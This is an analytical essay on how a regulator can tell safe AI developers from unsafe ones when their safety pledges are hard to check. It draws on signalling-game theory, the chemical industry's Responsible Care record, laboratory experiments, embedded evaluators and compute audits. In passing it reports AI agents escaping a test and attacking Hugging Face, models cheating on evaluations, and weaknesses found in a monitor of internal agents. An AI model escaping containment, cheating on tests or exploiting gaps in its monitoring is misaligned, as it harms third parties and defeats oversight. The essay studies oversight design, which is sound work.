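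Williams and Freund, who study AI governance, were at first critical of Anthropic's new policy but became more favourable. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest account of what a company will do to a promise it won't keep. They still worry that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they note that the company largely assesses its own work under the new policy.

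I think Anthropic's open withdrawal of the promise is some evidence that the promise constrained the company. If breaking it would have had no consequences, Anthropic could have left it in the policy and ignored it. Instead it accepted months of criticism, presumably because it expected a breach to become public and do more harm, or because it disliked making a promise it no longer meant to keep. Both an honest developer and an unsafe one that feared exposure would withdraw such a promise. An unsafe developer could certainly have made the promise in 2023 too, when the condition for pausing lay in the future and the developer would decide whether it had been met.

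### What developers gave up in 2026

Actions that require money or time should be harder to fake than promises. Three actions from the summer of 2026 are worth comparing with the pledges.

Anthropic published an estimate that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July went to safety research. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company considers this figure conservative because it excludes work that makes models both safer and more capable, and the computing power that runs its safety filters. Anthropic also cautions that the share doesn't measure its overall effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model.

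The 6% estimate is fairly believable, because a developer that wanted to mislead people would probably have invented a more flattering number. It is still weak evidence of commitment, because an unsafe developer could report the same share by changing what it counts. Suppose a tenth of a company's research computing power goes to work that improves both safety and capability. Reclassifying that work as safety would raise the share from 6% to 16% without changing how any of the computing power is used. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that would hold up even if companies reframed their activities this way.

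Anthropic's published figures are easy to misread. IT之家 reports that safety work made up about 12% of the computing power used for AI-led research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead describes 12% as AI-led work's share of all research computing power. To know whether 6% for safety is high or low, a regulator would also need other developers' figures, calculated in the same way. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling computing power among "the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That is true of the total, but verifying the share used for safety still requires an auditor, as Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

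OpenAI's main disclosures were about monitoring and a pause. In July, its agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. On 7 August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in tests that the company could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI then introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work, which adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers, and promised not to pass this cost on to customers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*).

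The 20% applies only to the monitored work. If that were a tenth of the company's computing, the system would add 2% to its total computing costs. An unsafe developer might well have paid that much after an attack on another company, if only to avoid lawsuits and government intervention. It would be more likely to switch the monitoring off once attention had moved elsewhere. Monitoring is an installment cost, so one announcement in August can't show that OpenAI was still paying in December.

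Safeguards can also lapse without anyone outside noticing. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports an 11-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in its own Risk Report. Anthropic could have hidden the gap by leaving it out of the report, so the disclosure counts in its favour even though the lapse counts against it.

The two companies' figures on monitoring can't be compared, because OpenAI published what its system costs and Anthropic published what its system catches. According to IT之家, Anthropic's system blocked about one in 47,000 actions by AI agents in August, and people review about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts it flags each week.

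The pause is the most promising of these signals. OpenAI stopped one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and used the time to strengthen and attack its own research systems. It also put its largest planned training run on hold but continued with smaller ones. Pausing slows a developer down, and an unsafe developer may value speed more than a safe one does. A company two months ahead of its nearest rival would lose about a quarter of its lead by halting for two weeks.

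Even so, this pause is hard to interpret. OpenAI had just suffered a serious failure, and in June the American government had shown it was willing to force a developer to withdraw its models. An unsafe developer that expected an order to stop would gain by stopping first. Outsiders also had only the company's word for what it had halted. Constantin notes that two senior OpenAI figures made the same statements on social media, but they were not independent sources.

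Anthropic responded that it had no need to slow down. A pause can show that a company takes safety seriously, that it had neglected something, or often both. A developer that already had good controls would have less reason to stop and install them, so Anthropic's refusal doesn't necessarily count against it.

Pledges were a poor guide to which company would pause. Anthropic had made the best-known promise to pause but withdrew it in February, and six months later OpenAI halted some of its training. A regulator that had ranked the two companies by their pledges alone would probably have expected the reverse. This is only one case, however, and the companies may have faced different dangers.

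### What happened when chemical companies made promises

Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme in the chemical industry, allows a better test because American law provides a separate record of companies' pollution. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. The American chemical manufacturers' trade association responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Companies adopted principles and codes of practice and assessed their own progress, with no explicit penalties for falling short.

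King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using data from the Toxics Release Inventory. Large plants must by law report their emissions of listed chemicals to this inventory. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how toxic it was. Because big plants emit more and some products are dirtier to make than others, they compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business. They then examined which companies joined and whether members improved faster than non-members.

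Companies that polluted more were more likely to join the programme. After it began, members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit sanctions.

Neighbours who took a plant's membership as a sign that it was clean would therefore have been wrong on average. One likely explanation is that the worst polluters had the most to gain from a better reputation, and joining was only a small burden if they changed nothing. AI safety pledges carry the same risk if signing them brings lighter scrutiny.

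The earliest signers had the best scores in the White House study, which seems to suggest the opposite, but those scores come from the companies' own documents. Members of Responsible Care would probably also have looked better than non-members if judged by their published policies, since the programme required them to adopt written codes. King and Lenox could compare emissions instead because the government was already collecting figures from both groups, although the record was imperfect because plants reported those figures themselves. No comparable public record exists of AI developers' internal practices.

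AI also lacks a good comparison group, because nearly all the leading American developers signed the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report whether a commitment changed what they did, because people can rarely tell this from public documents.

### Why the record can't identify the safe developers

OpenAI's compute pledge and Anthropic's promise to pause both failed. They were hard to check, but they were also very expensive to keep. The goal that Anthropic met early was more specific and probably much cheaper. These cases are too few to show whether developers abandon promises because nobody can check them or because they cost too much.

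Developers also choose which promises to make and how to word them. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI and considers laboratories' voluntary commitments the weakest design, adding that they are voluntary because the laboratories designed them that way. A cautious company might promise little and do a lot, and would then have no broken promises.

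Above all, nobody observes a developer's true type. King and Lenox could measure emissions but not whether a company would have cut them in private, and in AI even the conduct is mostly out of sight. To learn from a dropped promise, a regulator needs to know how often safe and unsafe developers would each drop it:

belief after the promise is dropped = prior × safe drop rate / (prior × safe drop rate + (1 − prior) × unsafe drop rate)

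Suppose that, under strong competition, 60% of safe developers and 90% of unsafe ones would abandon a promise to pause. A regulator that is 50% confident a developer is safe should lower that confidence to 40% when the developer abandons its promise. If 85% of safe developers would do the same, the regulator's confidence should fall only to about 49%. Anthropic's critics think that a safe developer would usually have kept its promise, while the company's argument implies that even a safe developer would have had to drop it. To choose between these figures, a regulator would need to know how many safe developers have dropped such promises, and nobody can count them without first knowing which developers are safe.

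## Where do the assumptions about the regulator's beliefs fail?

When a regulator can't infer from the record what a developer's behaviour means, it can use the refinements to reason about it instead. To do so, it must share a prior with the developers, know each type's costs and rewards, and update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. When a developer does something unexpected, the regulator must work out which type had more reason to do it. Developers must also expect the regulator to reason this way.

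No real regulator meets all these conditions. Some failures only mean that a safe developer must spend more to stand out, while others leave the regulator unable to tell safe developers from unsafe ones.

### Misjudging the cost of a signal

*Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2017) points out that standard refinements implicitly assume that players are certain of one another's payoffs, but an AI regulator has to estimate developers' payoffs. In the running example, full trust is worth 12 and a week of testing costs a safe developer 1. Suppose the regulator thinks a week costs an unsafe developer 3, so it accepts 4 weeks as proof of safety, but the true cost is 2. Imitation then costs 8 and earns 12. If 30 of the industry's 60 developers are unsafe, all 30 will complete the test, and the regulator will be certain that they are safe.

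| True weekly cost to an unsafe developer | Result if the regulator accepts 4 weeks | Weeks that would deter imitation | What a safe developer would then keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Types separate, with a week more than necessary | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | Types separate | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | Every unsafe developer imitates and gains 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | Every unsafe developer imitates and gains 8 | 12 | 0 |

If the regulator overestimates what a week of testing costs an unsafe developer, the test no longer separates safe developers from unsafe ones. A longer test can fix this as long as a week still costs an unsafe developer clearly more than a safe one. Underestimating the cost only makes safe developers waste a little money. A regulator that can't decide whether the weekly cost is 2 or 3 should therefore ask for 6 weeks, which makes safe developers spend at most 2 more than they needed to.

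Developers have no reason to correct the regulator when it wrongly trusts a 4-week test, because both safe and unsafe developers gain from the mistake and only the public loses. A safe developer keeps 8, compared with 6 if the test were long enough, and an unsafe developer keeps 4 instead of nothing.

Safe developers would change their minds once the regulator noticed that some tested developers were unsafe. If the regulator kept the 4-week test, its confidence that a tested developer was safe would fall to 67%, at which point unsafe developers would gain nothing by imitating safe ones. Half of the unsafe developers would still imitate, and safe developers would keep only 4.

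The cost is hard to estimate because it is mostly what a careless company would have to spend on repairs, and careless companies won't volunteer that figure. The cost can also fall quickly as AI tools get better at finding and fixing faults.

### Different priors and slow updating

A shared prior matters less than accurate costs, because the 4 weeks of testing needed to deter an unsafe developer don't depend on the prior. The prior does matter when the test is too short to deter unsafe developers. Suppose testing is capped at 3 weeks and half of developers are safe, but the regulator thinks 90% are. It will trust tested developers enough that every unsafe developer will imitate the safe ones by testing, whereas only a third would if the regulator's prior were accurate.

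Developers can also misjudge the regulator's prior. If they think it believes 80% of developers are safe, undefeated equilibrium predicts that nobody will test. But if the regulator's prior is actually 50%, it will expect safe developers to test for 4 weeks and conclude that those without tests are unsafe. A safe developer that skips testing because of this mistake gets a payoff of 0 instead of 8.

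Slow updating does less harm. If the regulator moves only halfway from its prior of 50% to the belief that Bayes' rule requires, it will be 75% sure that a developer that tests is safe and 25% sure that one that doesn't is safe. The difference is worth 6 to a developer, so 2 weeks of testing are enough to deter unsafe developers from imitating safe ones. Safe developers keep 7 instead of 8, and unsafe ones get 3 instead of nothing. Safe developers still test and unsafe ones still don't, although the regulator infers less from this than it should.

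A regulator might also sort signals into rough groups. *On the robustness of the full-information separating equilibrium in multi-sender signaling games* (Yehezkel, 2006) describes experiments by Müller and colleagues in which people judged firms' costs from their prices. Participants mostly divided prices into two zones, so a small departure from the expected price hardly changed their beliefs, but a large one changed them a lot. A regulator that sorted tests into "long" and "short" could still separate the types if it drew the line at 4 weeks. If it drew the line at 3½ weeks, an unsafe developer would gain by running a long test, because it would spend 10.5 for a reward of 12.

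### Can a regulator learn what signals mean?

The learning defence of the refinements relies on experience instead of reasoning. Fudenberg and He (2017) illustrate it with a small example in *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games*. A sender can stay out and get 0, or come in and face the receiver's response. A good response gives the high type a payoff of 2 and the low type a payoff of 1, while a bad response gives them −2 and −3. In one equilibrium, both types stay out because they expect a bad response. This equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion but fails D1.

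Impatient senders who expect the worst never enter, so they never find out whether they were right. Patient senders accept early losses in order to find out. The high type's payoff is always 1 higher than the low type's, so it keeps trying for longer. The receiver therefore sees many high types among the senders who enter, and learns to respond well. In one version with specific starting beliefs, this happens if senders value a payoff in the next period at least 92% as much as the same payoff now. Safe AI developers should likewise experiment more with voluntary testing, since they lose 1 instead of 3 in each unrewarded week.

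Fudenberg and He's main model has a vast population of long-lived senders and receivers who meet at random and anonymously. Senders' types never change, and overall behaviour is stable. An AI regulator deals with a few companies that it knows by name. If 39% of the developers that volunteer for tests were unsafe, a group of six volunteers would still all prove to be safe about 5% of the time. Several new models from each company wouldn't add much evidence, because the type belongs to the company.

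The regulator's knowledge also goes out of date. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less often than its predecessor, Opus 5. A regulator that had learned to interpret results from one generation of models would have to start again with the next.

The most serious difference is that Fudenberg and He's receivers learn the sender's type after each meeting, while a regulator that clears an unsafe developer may discover its mistake only after an accident. If an unsafe developer has a 10% chance of a visible accident each year and a safe one has none, a year without a visible accident should raise a regulator's belief that the developer is safe only from 50% to about 53%. Fudenberg and He warn that "a great many outcomes can persist" if receivers who care about the type learn neither the type nor their own payoff.

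Developers can hold on to wrong beliefs too. *Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment* (Fudenberg and Vespa, 2019) reports an experiment in which 604 students played a similar game for 120 rounds. "Red" senders always did best by coming in, while "Blue" senders did best by coming in only if the chance of a good response was more than about 77%. Towards the end, receivers gave the good response over 95% of the time, but about half of the senders who were permanently Blue still settled on staying out. Almost all of those who stayed out had gathered very little information about how receivers behaved.

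When the computer drew a new type for each sender in every round, only about 30% of senders stayed out when they were Blue. Senders had learned how receivers responded from the rounds in which they were Red. A real developer can't learn this way because it experiences only its own type. A safe developer that wrongly expects a regulator to be suspicious of voluntary tests may never volunteer for one.

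### What people do in signalling experiments

Laboratory experiments provide the repetition that AI regulators lack. Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990), in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, ran 13 sessions with students and with technical staff from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The sender was one of two equally likely types and chose among three messages. The receiver then chose among three responses. Most games lasted ten rounds, and players had a new anonymous partner each round and earned 25 cents per point. Six of the games had two equilibria, one of which satisfied a stricter rule than the other. The table gives the results for rounds 6 to 10.

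| Stricter rule in the game | Play that fitted the stricter rule | Play that fitted only the looser rule | Play that fitted neither equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every response makes sense under some belief | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Intuitive criterion | 68% | 3% | 29% |
| Divinity | 43% | 10% | 47% |
| Universal divinity | 37% | 32% | 31% |
| Never a weak best response | 20% | 43% | 37% |
| Strategic stability | 56% | 6% | 38% |

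The intuitive criterion predicted play well in the game designed to test it. In one 20-round session, all play in the last ten rounds fitted the criterion. Universal divinity, which uses the same reasoning as D1, did little better than the looser rule it was compared with. In another 20-round session, only 23% of play in the last ten rounds fitted universal divinity, while 47% fitted the looser rule.

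How well the intuitive criterion predicted play also depended on the game. Both equilibria in the divinity game satisfy it, yet together they account for only 53% of play. Banks and colleagues conclude that no refinement predicted well in every game. Senders often chose the message from the equilibrium that gave their own type a higher payoff, so the two types behaved differently even where theory predicted pooling. Developers' choices may similarly reveal more to a regulator than they would in a pooling equilibrium.

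Which equilibrium players reach can depend on details that the refinements ignore. Brandts and Holt (1993), in *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, changed the payoffs without changing the set of equilibria. Players more often reached the equilibrium that satisfied the intuitive criterion under some payoffs, and the one that violated it under others. According to *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games*, Brandts and Holt had predicted that the way people form beliefs could lead them to the less refined equilibrium.

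Early experience could mislead an AI regulator in the same way. Suppose the first few developers to volunteer for outside testing all had an embarrassing accident beforehand. The regulator may learn to associate volunteering with trouble, and safe developers will then avoid volunteering, even though testing would cost them less than it costs unsafe developers.

Two other experiments cast doubt on how much people reason about why somebody deviated. In *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets*, firms that knew their own value could burn money to impress investors. The reasoning behind the intuitive criterion often predicted badly when another equilibrium was better for everyone, and investors based their bids mainly on what they had seen firms do before. In *Forward induction and the excess capacity puzzle*, Brandts, Cabrales and Charness (2003) tested Bagwell and Ramey's argument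 about firms that invest in capacity to keep rivals out. Contrary to the argument, the established firm tended to keep the market.

Doubts about the other side's reasoning can make signals more expensive without making them uninformative. *Violations of the Intuitive Criteria in Team Play* (Cooper and Kagel, 2003) describes a game in which an established firm chooses its output to convince a rival to stay out of the market. A low-cost firm could prove its type by choosing an output of 6, because a high-cost firm would lose by choosing 6 whatever the rival did. In one session with eight two-person teams, many chose 7 instead. Some argued that a lower output should be enough, but that 7 was "safe" because opponents might not have worked this out.

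They had good reason to be cautious. In the final rounds, rivals entered half the time after seeing an output of 6 and never after seeing 7. With an output of 6, the low-cost firm earned 592 if the rival stayed out and 316 if it entered, an average of 454. With an output of 7, it earned 574, since the rival always stayed out. Similarly, suppose a fifth week of testing would be sure to convince the regulator. An AI developer should then do the fifth week if it sees more than a one-in-twelve chance that the regulator will dismiss 4 weeks, because the extra week costs 1 and the reward is 12.

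*Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings* (Jeitschko and Normann, 2011) compared exact signals with noisy ones. Its 160 participants played 40 rounds, taking turns as workers and managers. Low-type workers naturally preferred an effort of 40 and high types 50, but either could work harder to impress the manager. The manager saw the exact effort in some sessions and a randomly distorted figure in others, then decided whether to hire. For the second half of the experiment, the table compares the gap between the two types' efforts with the theory's prediction.

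| High types among workers | What the manager saw | Predicted gap in effort | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Exact effort | 14.1 | 7.2 |
| One third | Noisy effort | 12.5 | 7.6 |
| Two thirds | Exact effort | 0 | 4.0 |
| Two thirds | Noisy effort | 6.0 | 5.8 |

The theory predicted the direction of most differences between treatments but was often wrong about their size. When signals were exact and a third of workers were high types, it predicted that managers would hire every high type and no low types. Instead, they hired 61% of high types and 23% of low types, so about 57% of the workers they hired were high types.

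In 12 of 14 comparisons, the theory predicted the results more accurately when signals were noisy. Jeitschko and Normann suggest that noise in the model resembles the mistakes people make anyway. A regulator would be wise to use models that allow for errors, even if it can measure the signal exactly. Its staff have more time and expertise than students in a laboratory, but a developer still can't be sure how they will interpret a signal.

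### Changing types, political aims and disagreement about safety

A developer can change type when it replaces its chief executive or a rival overtakes it. Suppose the reward of 12 is three years of lighter scrutiny, worth 4 a year, and a fifth of the remaining safe developers become unsafe each year. After a single 4-week test, the regulator would be 80% sure that a developer was still safe one year later and 64% sure two years later.

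The regulator could instead require 1⅓ weeks of testing every year. Each test would cost an unsafe developer 4, the whole of that year's reward. A developer that stayed safe would pay 4 over three years, the same as for one long test. So even if developers can change type, separating the safe from the unsafe needn't cost much more, provided that each new test costs little to set up. Under any schedule, though, a developer that becomes unsafe the week after its test will go undetected until the next one.

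Political aims can be a bigger problem because the reward then no longer depends on what the regulator believes. A government that has already decided to favour a national champion will clear it whatever the tests find, so the company has no reason to signal. After the American government's reversal over Anthropic's models in June 2026, developers may also doubt that good evidence will lead to stable treatment.

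If every developer saw only a one-in-four chance that the regulator would act on the evidence, the expected reward would fall from 12 to 3. One week of testing would then deter unsafe developers and leave safe ones with 2, so the types would still separate. But if an unsafe developer has good political connections and is sure of the full 12 if it passes, deterring it takes four weeks of testing. A safe developer without connections still expects only 3, so it will test for at most three weeks. Separation fails because the two types expect different rewards for the same evidence.

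The regulator and a developer may also disagree about what safety is. A company might work hard to prevent its models from escaping human control but think that filtering offensive answers is a waste of time. If the test mainly checks those filters, passing it will cost the company as much as it costs an unsafe developer.

Suppose 10 of the 30 safe developers are in this position. They don't take the test, so the regulator can't distinguish them from the 30 unsafe ones and gives each of these 40 developers a 25% chance of being safe. An untested developer then gets 3, which lowers the gain from passing to 9, so 3 weeks of testing are enough to deter imitation. The 20 safe developers that agree with the regulator each keep 9. The test now separates developers that share the regulator's priorities from all the others, including the 10 safe ones that skipped it.

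Comparing developers can help when they all know the disputed fact, such as how dangerous a new training method is. Yehezkel shows that if more than two senders share the same information, an equilibrium exists in which they all act as they would if the receiver knew it too. If one sender deviates slightly, the receiver can rely on the others. Comparing them doesn't help with a fact that only one company knows about itself.

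### When rivals and customers are watching too

Evidence of safety may also reach competitors. Suppose that publishing test results reveals enough about a model to cost any developer 3 in lost advantage. Three weeks of testing are then enough to deter an unsafe developer, because its total cost reaches 12. A safe developer can still signal its safety, but it pays 6 and keeps 6 instead of 8. If publication instead costs a safe developer 9 and an unsafe one nothing, deterring the unsafe one takes 4 weeks of testing, which would cost the safe one 13 in total. The safe developer will then stay silent, and the regulator may mistake it for an unsafe one.

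*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses the example of Anthropic's announcement in April that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. The warning helped others repair the flaws, but it also advertised a powerful model. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding acknowledges that it's impossible to tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

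In Ding's model, a laboratory has verifiable evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish a warning. A rival then decides whether to speed up its own research. In the numerical example, 70% of laboratories with such evidence are technically advanced, and speeding up benefits the rival only if the laboratory has at least a 60% chance of being advanced. A warning is worth 4 to the laboratory, minus a reporting cost that varies between 0 and 12. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and a less advanced one loses 1.

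If the rival never sped up in response to warnings, 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, so it would gain by speeding up. It would not gain if it always sped up, because more advanced laboratories would keep quiet and the share would fall to 44%. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after about 61% of warnings, which keeps the share at exactly 60%. It often takes this extra risk even though it fully believes that the danger is real.

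Among laboratories with evidence of danger, 18% of the advanced ones and 28% of the others issue a warning. A regulator that treated silence as a sign of carelessness would therefore judge the advanced laboratories most harshly, and these have the most to lose to a rival.

Rewarding warnings can increase the risk of an accident. Raising the value of a warning from 4 to 7 increases the share of all projects that produce one from 4.2% to 7.7%, but the rival then speeds up after every warning. As a result, warnings go from lowering the chance of an accident by 0.02 percentage points to raising it by 0.08. Without any outside reward, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in this model, because the laboratory would also suffer from an accident and warns only when that is worthwhile. When a public warning is worth 4, adding a confidential channel means the rival speeds up after 8% of public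 warnings instead of 61%. The reduction in accident risk grows to 0.16 percentage points, even though confidential reports reach fewer of the people who could repair the flaw.

When warnings are worth 1 or less to a laboratory, the model has another equilibrium in which nobody warns, because the rival would take any warning as proof of an advanced laboratory. The intuitive criterion allows this equilibrium, since either kind of laboratory would gain by warning if the rival didn't react. D1 rules it out, because a less advanced laboratory would gain under a wider range of the rival's reactions. The prediction that somebody will warn therefore depends on the kind of reasoning behind D1, which did little better than its looser alternative in Banks and colleagues' experiment.

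Customers can cause the opposite problem by making tests too attractive. Suppose they value testing enough to pay any developer 2 for each week of it. After this payment, a week of testing costs an unsafe developer only 1, so it takes 12 weeks to deter that developer. A safe developer earns 1 a week and would do all 12. But if evaluators can offer only 4 weeks, every unsafe developer will take the test, and the regulator will learn nothing from it.

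Ding's rival accepts that the danger is real. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examines what happens when rivals suspect exaggeration. Two laboratories each have a private warning system and decide whether to share its evidence and whether to start a costly safety project. Both may wait for too high a level of risk before acting, for fear of losing their place in the race, so even compelling warnings don't lead to joint action. A laboratory can also destroy trust in its evidence by disclosing it selectively to make a danger look worse.

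Suppose a serious danger exists in 20% of cases, and a laboratory always warns of it but also raises a false alarm in half of the other cases to slow its rival down. Only a third of its warnings are true. If the fear of exposure cuts false alarms to 5% of the other cases, 83% of its warnings are true. The ICML paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. A regulator that depends on a developer's own account of a danger is rarely in that position.

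## How can a regulator give a hard-to-check commitment weight?

A safety promise can set a safe developer apart only if an unsafe one would lose by making it. A regulator can bring that about by raising the chance of catching a breach, raising the penalty for one, or favouring promises that are easier for a safe developer to keep than for an unsafe one. In 2026 the biggest change was in the chance of detection, because leading developers began letting outside assessors work inside their companies.

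### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with nearly the same access to a developer's internal systems and staff as an employee. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. The attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so testing the finished model could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

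In October 2026, Anthropic gave employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares these staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable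 to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer visit, also with restricted access.

| Arrangement | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, close to an employee's access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
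| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The ban on publishing results about internal models matters most for hard-to-check commitments, because many of these commitments concern what a developer does before release. Transluce will give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside management will see them, but the public won't.

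Apollo also can't publish anything based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This weakens one of the main advantages of working inside a company, which is that an employee may mention a problem that no document records. However, Apollo can report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, and Transluce will list the requests for access that OpenAI turned down. A regulator can then ask about specific refusals.

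Inviting evaluators can also be a signal. The visit takes up staff time at any company, but an unsafe developer also risks exposure. That difference shrinks if the developer can limit the evaluators to areas where it has nothing to hide. Both companies now have evaluators, so a regulator will learn more from the terms each accepted than from the invitations.

Even a short visit can uncover problems that outsiders could not find by testing a released model. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that monitored OpenAI's internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities in it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

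### What a partly redacted report reveals

The most detailed result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks holding about 15 interviews and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast.

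The public can't check much of the reasoning. METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

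The report shows what access can add to a developer's own account, although it measures how fast Anthropic's models improve, not how seriously the company takes safety. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public Risk Report that the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold, which would have seemed further away to someone who had read only the public report.

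The redactions may be only weak evidence that a developer is unsafe, because safe developers have trade secrets too. Suppose 80% of safe developers and 90% of unsafe ones would redact this kind of material. A regulator that was 50% sure a developer was safe should then lower its confidence only to 47% after seeing the redactions. If developers had no innocent reason to hide evidence, the regulator could assume the worst about anything missing, because a developer with good evidence would show it.

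More seriously, redaction makes it hard to judge the evaluator. Suppose three quarters of evaluators are tough and give a good report to 90% of safe developers and 20% of unsafe ones. The rest are friendly and give everyone a good report. The regulator can't tell tough evaluators from friendly ones without seeing their evidence.

| Report on the developer | Regulator's belief if it can't see the evidence | Belief if the evidence proves that the evaluator is tough |
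|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 70% | 82% |
| Unfavourable | 11% | 11% |

In this example, an unfavourable report keeps its full weight as evidence, because a friendly evaluator would never write one. A regulator can therefore give considerable weight to METR's finding about the warning threshold despite the redactions, since Anthropic would presumably have preferred a different finding. The regulator should be more careful with METR's agreement that risk was low.

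Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the same argument for publishing as much evidence as possible, and adds that publication would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) suggests that some assessments need few redactions. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and found that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But the report was about AI agents escaping control, and companies probably have fewer valuable secrets about that than about how to train models faster.

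The November assessment omitted a check that bears directly on the safety budget. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but that Anthropic stopped the check before METR reached a conclusion. Anthropic may have had an ordinary reason, such as a shortage of time. If only 20% of safe developers would stop such a check, compared with 60% of unsafe ones, the regulator's confidence that the developer is safe should fall from 50% to 25%. If both would stop it equally often, that confidence shouldn't change. Nobody knows these rates, so the regulator's best response is to ask for the check again.

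### Auditing the share of computing power

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which Larsen and Dean published in November, explains how such a check could work. They want outsiders to be able to verify that a company has moved computing power away from making its models more capable. Their method has four steps:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the chip-hours used and details such as who ran it and on what code and data.
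2. It converts the hours on different chips to a common unit. AI tools and human reviewers then classify each job as capabilities work or not, and the company estimates how much capacity stood idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its estimated error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

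Work that makes models both safer and more capable counts as capabilities work, so a company cannot raise its safety share by relabelling it as safety work.

The random sample can catch large errors with little effort. It draws projects in proportion to the computing power they use. If a company had mislabelled a tenth of this computing power, the chance that at least one of 30 sampled projects was mislabelled would be about 96%. If it had mislabelled only 2%, the chance would be about 45% for one disclosure and 95% after five disclosures, which would take ten weeks. These figures assume that readers would recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which will be difficult in borderline cases.

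Larsen and Dean don't think the basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. Logs can be incomplete and classifications can be wrong. They estimate that an audit with additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure.

Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety. If the audit's error is 6 percentage points of all computing power, it could be larger than the share the audit was meant to measure. For example, if half of a company's computing power goes to research and 6% of that half goes to safety, safety gets 3% of the total. An audit that found 3% would be consistent with any true share from zero to 9%.

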